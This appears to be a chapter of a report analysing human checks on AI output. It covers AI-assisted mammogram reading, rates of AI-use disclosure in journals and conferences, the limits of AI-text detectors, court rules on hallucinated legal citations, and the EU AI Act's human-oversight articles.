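### Choosing what to review

Second opinions take expert time that many services don't have. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, each double-check of a medicine took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Nearly all of that time went on checks with no clear benefit.

The screening data give a rough comparison of what different readings achieve. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. The Swedish figures come from the first 39,996 women in the AI group and exclude time spent in consensus meetings.

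| Reading | Readings per cancer found | Hours per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader for every woman, Netherlands | 1,207 per extra cancer | 24 |
| One reader, AI score 1 to 7, Sweden | 5,077 | 102 |
| One reader, AI score 8 or 9, Sweden | 212 | 4 |
| Two readers, AI score 10, Sweden | 28 | About half an hour |

Radiologists find more cancers per reading on images with high scores. Three-quarters of the women in the Swedish AI group had scores of 7 or below, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. If nobody had read those images, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and missed at least those six cancers, out of 244. They would probably have missed others over time, because no reader would catch the software's mistakes if it became less accurate. Radiologists may also have looked less closely when they knew a score was low, so more than six cancers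 could have been visible.

Warren and colleagues suggest that women with very high AI scores could skip arbitration and go straight to the clinic. This would protect correct AI findings from being overruled. However, in the Swedish data, automatically recalling all 490 women in the top category would have added 301 whom radiologists had decided not to recall, and raised the group's total recalls by 35%.

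Another approach is to review cases where the person and the machine disagree. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a lending field experiment in which the gains came from correcting these cases, with no general change in how readily the lender approved loans. Human intervention helped only when reviewers based it on identifiable signals rather than intuition. Requiring reviewers to name the signal also lets the next person check it.

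Reviewing only the cases where a person and a machine disagree misses the errors they share, but an extra independent reader can catch some of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which AI read every mammogram after two radiologists, who couldn't see its results. A high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting, even when both radiologists had cleared the woman. This arrangement didn't reduce the number of readings, but it did better than double reading alone.

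A lender can also review a random sample of cases on which everyone agrees, much as LendingClub did. This works less well in cancer screening, where errors are rare. A random sample of 2,000 cleared women would include only three or four whose cancer appeared within two years, based on the rate of interval cancers in the Swedish control group. A screening service learns more by tracing every interval cancer and reviewing the images, the AI's score and each reader's decision.

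## How often people disclose AI use

Journals have to ask authors whether they used AI, whereas breast-screening software records who read each image. Most leading journals now ask, and we can use their records to test whether authors disclose AI use when asked.

### What a general policy achieves

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them (70%) required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy that the researchers could find. The researchers also searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025.

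When He and Bu compared journals with and without a policy, they found that AI use had grown by about the same amount in both groups. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported instead that disclosure rates were similar. Similar growth in use is a weaker criticism of the policies than similar disclosure rates would be, because authors can follow a disclosure rule and still use AI.

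Two-thirds of the 76 disclosure statements appeared in journals with policies, and 70% of the journals had policies. This suggests that a policy alone makes little difference, but the comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before then.

### Estimating hidden use

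A low disclosure rate is only a problem if many more authors used AI. He and Bu estimated how many did from the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts, using a method from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The method treats a batch of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text. If α is the share of AI text, the expected frequency of a word in the batch is:

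(1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

Suppose people write "intricate" 10 times per million words and a language model writes it 110 times. If it appears 30 times per million words in this year's abstracts, α is 20%. The real calculation finds the value of α that best fits all the adjectives together.

He and Bu's estimate of AI use for early 2025 works out at roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosure rate. They conclude that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. That conclusion is too precise, because their method gives one figure for a whole batch of papers and can't identify which ones used AI. AI might have written all of one abstract in six, or edited parts of many more.

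The estimate can also be wrong. He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can resemble AI text. People may also adopt words that chatbots use often, and those words change over time. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found that "crucial" became 21% less common in engineering abstracts between the first and second halves of 2025, while "paradigm" became 78% more common.

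He and Bu found similar trends with three other methods, so the rise in AI use is hard to doubt, though its exact size is uncertain. But they could not distinguish text that a model had lightly polished from text it wrote from scratch. Some journals don't ask authors to report light editing, so we don't know how many of the authors who didn't disclose AI use broke a rule.

### Giving authors a place to answer

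In a random sample of engineering articles, Cokyasar found statements about AI help with writing in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Of the 98 articles with a statement in 2025, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript. Cokyasar thinks Elsevier's large share also helps explain why He and Bu's figure was much lower, because they relied mostly on open-access copies and so probably saw few of Elsevier's subscription articles.

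Some medical journals go further and make every author answer a question about AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. In a later letter, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, the researchers gave a figure of up to 6% and suggested that authors may disagree about which uses need disclosing. Perlis told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use is "absolutely underreported".

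At 49 BMJ Group journals, authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%). In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) contrast this with earlier studies that estimated AI use at 28% to 76%. If those figures applied to the BMJ manuscripts, between one in 13 and one in five authors who used AI would have disclosed it. But surveys often ask whether researchers use AI at all, while the BMJ form asks about a single manuscript, so someone who used a chatbot for one paper in five could truthfully report AI use in a survey but declare it on only one of five forms.

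Checking the manuscripts themselves avoids this problem. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran an AI-text detector on submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, and it flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, although the publisher required it. Evanko and Di Natale's summary gives no disclosure rate, so it is unclear whether that figure covers all authors or only those with flagged text.

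Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined papers from two large conferences, ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and 64% of the 19,525 submissions contained a disclosure. EMNLP let authors disclose AI use in the paper or in a submission checklist, and 40% of the 3,216 accepted papers had a disclosure in either place.

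| Papers | How authors could disclose | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | Usually under a general policy | 0.1% |
| Engineering journals outside Elsevier, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Varied by publisher | 1.3% |
| Elsevier engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Separate declaration in the manuscript | 7.0% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Required question | 2.7% |
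| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Required question | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Checklist or main text | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section, encouraged | 64% |

Authors seem to disclose more when they have a specific place to do it, but this can't fully explain the differences in disclosure rates. The medical journals made their question compulsory and had a disclosure rate of 3% to 6%, while ICLR only encouraged a statement and had a rate of 64%. Authors have to answer a compulsory question, but "no" is the easiest answer because those who say yes then have to describe what the AI did.

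The conference papers are also more recent than most of the medical ones, and their authors probably use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it. A publisher could separate these causes by asking some authors, chosen at random, a direct question about AI use and showing the rest only the policy.

### Statements that tell readers little

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing, which the respondents saw little need to disclose, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This doesn't prove that authors hid the more important uses, because they probably use AI for editing far more often than for generating data.

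The researchers also found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. According to the statement, a language model had polished the text but played no part in the ideas or experiments, and the authors took full responsibility. A detector classed the statement as AI-generated. The statement may well have been true of all 95 papers, but a reviewer can't learn much about any one paper from such generic wording.

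To make disclosures more informative, Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template that lists the tasks readers care about most and asks authors to explain how they checked the AI's work. Authors could still copy from each other, but a specific check is harder to copy. If a team writes that AI produced its data-cleaning code and that two authors tested it, a reviewer knows to examine that code and what to ask about the tests.

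### Why detectors cannot police honesty

*AI and the research assistant* shows why a journal would fail if it used a detector to catch authors who don't disclose AI use. The study compared disclosures in economics working papers with the results of a detector for AI-like prose. About one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and the detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed it.

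At those rates, for every 80 papers a detector flags, 10 will include a disclosure of AI use, as will 60 papers it does not flag. An editor who assumed that authors were lying whenever a flagged paper had no disclosure would make accusations over 70 papers. Some of those authors may have used AI only for light editing that they did not think they had to report, and others may not have used it at all. The detector would not have revealed the AI use in the 60 unflagged papers if their authors had not disclosed it.

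The two measures overlap so little partly because they cover different activities. Four in five disclosures in the economics papers mentioned coding, data work or analysis, which leave no trace in the prose. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, made a closer comparison by counting only disclosures about writing. Of the 7,251 JAMA Network Open articles they checked, 15 had such a disclosure. The detector flagged six of the 15, along with 189 articles that disclosed nothing. It is meant to flag articles with more than 10% AI text, so the other nine may have contained too little.

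Detectors also flag human-written text as AI-generated, though how often depends on the detector. The one that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged up to 2.2% of the articles published in a month before ChatGPT existed. The one used on the cancer journals flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. Even a detector that made no such errors would not show who had been dishonest. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell whether a model had written, translated or edited a text, and a journal may have different rules for each.

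Authors also adapt to detectors. Avi Staiman writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that his author-services company gets more and more requests to remove signs of AI from texts. Some clients fear a detector, and others a sharp-eyed editor.

### Why people stay silent

Staiman, who has trained thousands of researchers in using AI, thinks they don't disclose their AI use mainly because they fear an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. The experiments on trust suggest this fear is reasonable. Staiman also blames unclear rules, extra work, weak enforcement and software with AI built in so smoothly that authors may not notice it. One young researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself.

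Freelancers give a different main reason for not disclosing AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 of them. Sixteen (39%) disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and three avoided disclosing it at all. Five volunteered the information, nine disclosed it with reassurances that they had stayed in control, and eight decided case by case. Most of those who kept quiet said they weren't afraid of the client's reaction but thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be unnecessary or awkward. People may not readily admit to fear in an interview, but the explanation is plausible, since people rarely tell clients which everyday software they used.

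Some freelancers took a client's silence about AI as permission to use it. In the researchers' surveys, nearly two-thirds of workers believed clients could usually recognise AI work, but clients rated their confidence in doing so at only 3.11 out of 5. About 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of workers said they would.

Written policies did not remove the confusion, because workers and clients disagreed about what counted as a "minor" use of AI. When a policy banned AI, clients expected workers who used it anyway to disclose this, but workers often saw the ban as a reason to say nothing, since disclosure would prove they had broken it. Workers were more willing to disclose when the policy encouraged AI use.

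Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals who used AI at work at least once a week. Some took pride in hiding their AI use and saw the ability to remove its signs from a text as proof of their expertise. This is partly reasonable, because a person needs to know the subject to turn a bland draft into a good one. But someone can also delete the telltale phrases and leave the factual mistakes, and a colleague who checks the text then has fewer clues that it may be wrong.

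Interviews with 41 freelancers and 19 office workers can show why people disclose or hide AI use, but not how common each reason is. Xia and colleagues also left out anyone whose employer banned AI, and those workers may have the most reason to hide their use.

### A statement of responsibility instead

In *Back to Basics*, published in The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman argues that journals should worry less about which tools authors used. He proposes that authors tick the kinds of task they used AI for and give details only when that use could affect whether others can reproduce the results, as with data cleaning or statistics. They would not have to report help with prose. Every author would take full responsibility for the work "regardless of the tools used" and confirm that AI did not replace their judgement in analytical decisions. Staiman's company sells services to authors who write in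 English as an additional language, so he has an interest in rules that treat writing help as harmless.

Under Staiman's proposal, publishers would punish bad work and ignore undisclosed writing help. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* describes a paper that opened with a line left over from a chatbot's reply: "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic." The journal retracted it for suspected undisclosed AI use and for duplicated text and images. Under the proposal, the journal could still retract the paper for the duplication, but not for the chatbot's sentence alone.

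Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv will ban scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI content. The rule on references is easy to enforce because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

But a responsibility statement has some of the same weaknesses as a disclosure. The text that appeared in 95 ICLR submissions already included a promise of full responsibility, so authors can copy that too. And an author with automation bias could honestly confirm that AI did not replace their judgement, because people who defer to a machine often don't realise it. The verification certificates that some courts require are more specific, because the signer has to state that someone checked the content.

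Others want to keep disclosure and make the rules stricter. A critic named Glynn told Bradford, a journalist at The Scientist, that publishers should drop vague exemptions such as "light editing" and retract papers with clearly improper AI use faster. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosure can protect authors, because a statement made in advance is evidence of what they did if a detector later flags their paper. Disclosure can also help editors trace errors. If one version of a tool turned out to miscalculate, editors could find the affected papers, but only if the authors had named that version.

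The JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance keeps its disclosure rules and repeats that authors are responsible for accuracy however they produced the text, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). RheumNow says a disclosure must include the software's name, version and maker, the dates of use, how and where the authors used it, and a confirmation that they take responsibility. How and where the authors used the software is the most useful of these details to a reviewer. Fewer than half of the computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed wanted to know which model the authors had used.

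### Disclosure in clinics, courts and government

These figures are nearly all about writing, and most of the AI use that authors disclose is help with language. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier summary of the BMJ study, reports that 87% of those who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing. A doctor or benefits officer may instead use AI to help make a decision. A mistake can then do more harm, but admitting to AI use may also have worse consequences for them, so we can't assume that doctors would disclose it at the same rate as authors.

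The methods for estimating hidden use don't carry over well either. They count words, and a decision to recall a patient may contain no text to analyse. Judgments and clinical notes do contain text, but word frequencies would show only that AI had helped with the wording. A judge might decide a case alone and ask a chatbot to tidy the prose, or follow a chatbot's advice and write the judgment herself.

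A hospital or government office that supplies the AI can record its use automatically, as the researchers did in Strasbourg. That record won't include a chatbot on a doctor's own phone, so the hospital has to ask staff about such use, as a journal asks its authors. The freelancers' response to bans suggests that if the hospital forbids it, some staff will continue in secret.

The disclosure rates also don't measure how much work went unchecked, because an author may verify every line without disclosing AI use, or paste in the standard statement without checking the work. A hospital or court could test whether disclosure goes with better checking by auditing a random sample of work with and without disclosures and comparing the errors.

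## Court filings: from disclosing AI use to certifying that it was checked

When a lawyer relies too much on a chatbot, the mistake can be unusually easy to prove, because anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief in New York citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers blamed their limited research subscription for making federal cases hard to find. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

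Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He was alluding to Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, under which anyone who signs a filing vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their claims. So the lawyers had broken a rule decades older than ChatGPT, and courts have argued since then about whether they need another rule.

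Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then imported the invented opinion's full text. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer checking whether the case was real could have found it there.

### What the count of invented citations shows

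*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

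These figures don't measure how common invented citations are. The database lists court decisions that discuss the problem, so it misses every fake citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also includes cases that ended with only a warning. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't turn the count into a rate. Charlotin, who began collecting cases to find out whether the problem was real, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

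The count has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But some of the fall may only reflect delays in adding decisions to the database, which grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, at most 117 of those entries belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions added late. Judges may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them.

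### What people have to sign

Hundreds of American judges have issued orders or guidance on AI since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). The wording of these orders and guidance differs in important ways.

Miami-Dade County's courts required anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing to say so in the document and certify that they had verified every factual claim and citation (Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026). But people who concealed their AI use could avoid certifying anything, and they may be the ones most likely to have skipped the checks.

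The January order also covered any use of AI, including help with grammar. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* says that many law firms now put an AI certification in all relevant documents, whichever court they file in. That makes the certification as uninformative as the stock statement in the ICLR papers.

In May, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida replaced this order with a narrower one, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). It exempted grammar edits, citation checks and routine research on legal AI platforms. The research exemption is risky because those platforms hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library.

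General Order 210 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California is more specific about the check. On the court's *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), filers state which AI program they used and must certify that they checked the facts and law with printed law reports, traditional databases or "other reliable means outside of AI". A lawyer therefore can't comply by asking a second chatbot, which might repeat the first one's mistake.

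In Colorado, federal judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires every person who helped draft a filing to certify whether they used generative AI. Anyone who wants to hide it has to lie in writing rather than just leave out a sentence, which probably makes concealment less tempting. But only those who used AI have to certify that their citations are real.

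Robertson (2026), a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma, relies on the signer's existing duty. His *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* requires a human to verify the cited authorities but does not require disclosure of AI use. Under the heading "No Safe Harbor Through Disclosure", he adds that admitting to AI use does not excuse errors or reduce the penalty. In the neighbouring federal district, Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* makes filers name the AI tool and certify that they checked its work. *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, one order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, bans the use of AI to prepare filings, except for information found through search engines.

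| Rule | Who must add a statement | What it says about AI use | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade, January 2026 | Anyone who used generative AI | AI was used | Every fact and citation is verified |
| General Order 210 | Anyone who used AI to create content | Which program | Facts and law checked without AI |
| Wang | Everyone | Whether AI was used | If AI was used, a person reviewed its text and the citations are real |
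| Robertson | Nobody | Nothing | By signing, that authorities exist and are accurately represented |

Robertson's warning makes sense for a lawyer who hopes that a disclosure will excuse careless work. But other courts give credit for honesty after an error comes to light. In a June 2026 ruling quoted by Vaquill AI, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended lawyers for six months, but said that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they tried to correct the brief.

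### Why Florida replaced its local orders

By spring 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own AI orders. The courts in Miami-Dade and neighbouring Broward County issued matching orders in May to reduce these differences, as WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) reported. Nine days later, the Florida Supreme Court made both orders obsolete.

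The Supreme Court of Florida's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) called the local orders reasonable but said they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". The court amended the statewide rule on signatures, rule 2.515. From 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented party, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The court also barred lower courts from requiring AI disclosures or certificates of their own. Later in June, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026) withdrew that circuit's own order.

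Florida's appeal judges had earlier asked rules committees to consider amending the same rule to deal with AI, according to The Florida Bar.

The court made the change for the sake of uniformity and did not find that disclosure had failed to prevent false citations. The change is therefore better evidence of the burden of inconsistent rules than of whether disclosure works. The rules still differ for lawyers who also appear in federal court. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, one judge's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires every filing to certify whether AI was used.

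The new rule is an unusually light form of verification certificate, because filing a document counts as certifying that it was checked, and signers don't have to write anything extra. This saves effort, but it also removes the reminder that a written certificate gives people about to file. People without a lawyer may never learn that they have promised anything. Local courts may need to educate and warn them, which the Supreme Court left those courts free to do.

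The rule is strict about legal authorities. Signers vouch only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for a document, but the sentence about legal authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fake case has therefore made a false representation, although the judge must hear her side first and can decide not to punish her. The rule also covers less than the orders it replaced. Miami-Dade's May certificate, for example, covered facts, quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis as well as citations.

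### Judges who changed their minds, and a constitutional challenge

Some judges had already decided that requiring disclosure was not worthwhile. In 2023, Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered parties to disclose which AI tool they had used and how, Legal Dive reported. He withdrew the requirement about a year later because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered and rejected a certification rule.

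Dominguez Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, explains in *Between hype and fear* why she never issued an order on AI use. She argues that she can't judge whether a brief is accurate from knowing that a lawyer used AI, and that a certificate may even make the brief look more reliable than it is. She worries more about less obvious problems, such as over-reliance or slanted framing, which a disclosure doesn't reveal.

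Her first point is right about any single brief, but if briefs written with AI contain more errors on average, a busy clerk could still use a label to decide which ones to check first. Labels helped the Strasbourg radiologists, but a computer labelled every case, whereas a judge has to rely on lawyers to volunteer the information.

Judge Wang, who sits in the same district, heard a constitutional challenge to her own order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) quotes her April 2026 ruling in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*. The plaintiff argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his "work product", and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected all these arguments in one sentence as "without merit".

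The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the reasoning missing from the quoted passage. Courts already compel many statements, such as word counts and who paid for certain briefs, and free-speech rights are very limited in court proceedings. This seems persuasive, since a disclosure about drafting doesn't force anyone to express an opinion. The work-product objection deserves more thought. The doctrine protects the private preparation of a case. Naming ChatGPT reveals very little about that preparation, but an order like Fuentes's, which also asked how parties had used the tool, could reveal more. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the question could come up again.

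### When judges' own staff used AI

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Julien Neals's opinion in New Jersey attributed invented quotations to real cases, and Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named people who were not parties to the lawsuit. Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published the letters that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research against office policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both drafts had entered the public record before the usual review was complete.

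Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. These are informed checks, because the reviewer sees the draft, but they should be enough to reveal that a quotation is missing from the printed case.

Disclosure or certification by the parties would not have prevented these errors, because the rules for filings apply only to the people who come before the court. In both cases the lawyers caught the mistakes because they had a strong reason to read the ruling closely. A clerk's mistake about a person without a lawyer might have gone unnoticed for longer.

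### Whether disclosure rules reduce false citations

The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". Its evidence is that courts and opposing lawyers had caught more than 1,500 AI hallucinations across the United States by June 2026. That figure looks like the worldwide total, because UNC Law Library found only 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database around the same time.

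Even a correct total of invented citations would not show that disclosure rules fail. The total could be high because AI use grew so fast that invented citations increased despite the rules. Many of the cases also come from courts that never had a disclosure rule. To tell whether the rules work, we would need to compare the share of filings that contain invented citations in courts with and without a rule.

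A judge who cares enough to issue an AI order probably looks harder for fake citations, so her court could report more of them even if the order had reduced the true number. Rather than count reported cases, a fair comparison would run the same citation checker over every filing, or a random sample, and have a person confirm each apparent fake.

Florida would be a good place to try this. Some circuits adopted disclosure orders early in 2026 and others did not, and all of them came under the new rule on 15 June. Researchers could compare how the share of filings with invented citations changed in each group between late 2025 and spring 2026. A larger fall in the circuits with orders would be evidence that disclosure helped. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could also compare filings in Wang's cases with those in cases assigned to other Colorado judges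 who have no AI order.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5 filings in 1,000 contain an invented citation without a disclosure rule, and a rule halves that. Researchers would need about 9,400 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many came from the same lawyers. Software could check that many, but neither the National Law Review article nor the Florida ruling includes such a comparison. Whether disclosure rules work is therefore unproven either way.

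### Deterrence and fairness

The National Law Review article argues more convincingly that a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations is already breaking Rule 11, so making her certify that she checked them is unlikely to change her behaviour. Some lawyers are hard to deter. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another made-up case, then cited more of them in the next sentence.

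The usual penalties may also be too small to deter lawyers from skipping the check. Vaquill AI puts the median at $3,000 among American cases where a lawyer had to pay, though the largest penalty in its analysis was over $110,000. Suppose a brief takes an hour to check, the lawyer could bill $300 for that hour, one unchecked brief in 20 contains a fake case, and courts catch half of those. The expected penalty for not checking is then $75, much less than the $300 the lawyer gives up by checking. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from embarrassment, suspension and the loss of a client.

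This argument assumes that people know the risk and ignore it. It applies less well to people who represent themselves, who make up about 59% of the American entries. Some of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. A certificate could help them by listing what to check before they file, even if it doesn't deter a reckless lawyer.

People without lawyers also have the most to lose from badly designed rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements* acknowledges that AI can be especially helpful to them because they often lack resources. Dominguez Braswell fears that disclosure orders will discourage them from using it while well-funded firms keep using it. Wang's order allows her to strike any filing that lacks the certificate, though the person can refile it. Someone who had never used AI could lose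 time this way because she did not know she had to say so.

A certificate that applies to everyone gives nobody a reason to hide AI use and doesn't single out those who admit to it. Courts can also test the certificate, whereas they can rarely test a statement about AI use. The main drawback is that checking takes time and requires access to case law. Hicks points to free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records.

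The harder errors involve real cases. In February 2026, the same appeals court that declined to adopt a certification rule said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law" (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In a Delaware example, opponents complained of invented quotations in a brief, and the lawyers filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). A certificate that says only that the authorities exist would have been true of such a brief. The phrase "accurately cited" in Florida's rule may also cover false descriptions, but the rule doesn't define it.

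The National Law Review article proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's filing system can reject any citation without one. It says an invented case could never pass this test because it has no text. But the lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT to produce texts for their invented cases. To catch such cases, the system would have to check citations against official records instead of the filer's copies.

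If courts can do that, they could run the check before accepting a filing and show the results to the person submitting it. A warning would be safer than automatic rejection, because some genuine decisions will be missing from any database. The check would catch many invented cases without asking anyone whether they used AI, and it would help people without lawyers most. Someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

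## Laws that require human checks, and the police record on face matching

A lawyer who signs a Florida court filing personally vouches that her citations are real. Other laws require an institution, such as a police force, a clinic or a benefits office, to have a person check what an automated system produces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of these, and it mentions automation bias by name.

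### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The Act's main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for face recognition, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official copy of the current text, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

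People can be aware of the tendency to over-trust automated advice and still give in to it, as Puppart and Aru's students did when they accepted wrong answers after reading about ChatGPT's failings. A maker could perhaps meet this part of Article 14 with a page in the manual. The maker also has no control over how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour.

The organisation that uses the system does control this, and has its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Authority may matter most, since an official who gets into trouble for overruling the software has little reason to look for its mistakes. But neither article sets a test of competence, such as how many wrong outputs an overseer catches. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs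 for at least six months. An inspector could compare these with the officials' decisions, but many loans go bad long after the six months are up.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a name for a face in security footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both people start from the match, so each makes an informed check rather than giving an independent second opinion. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

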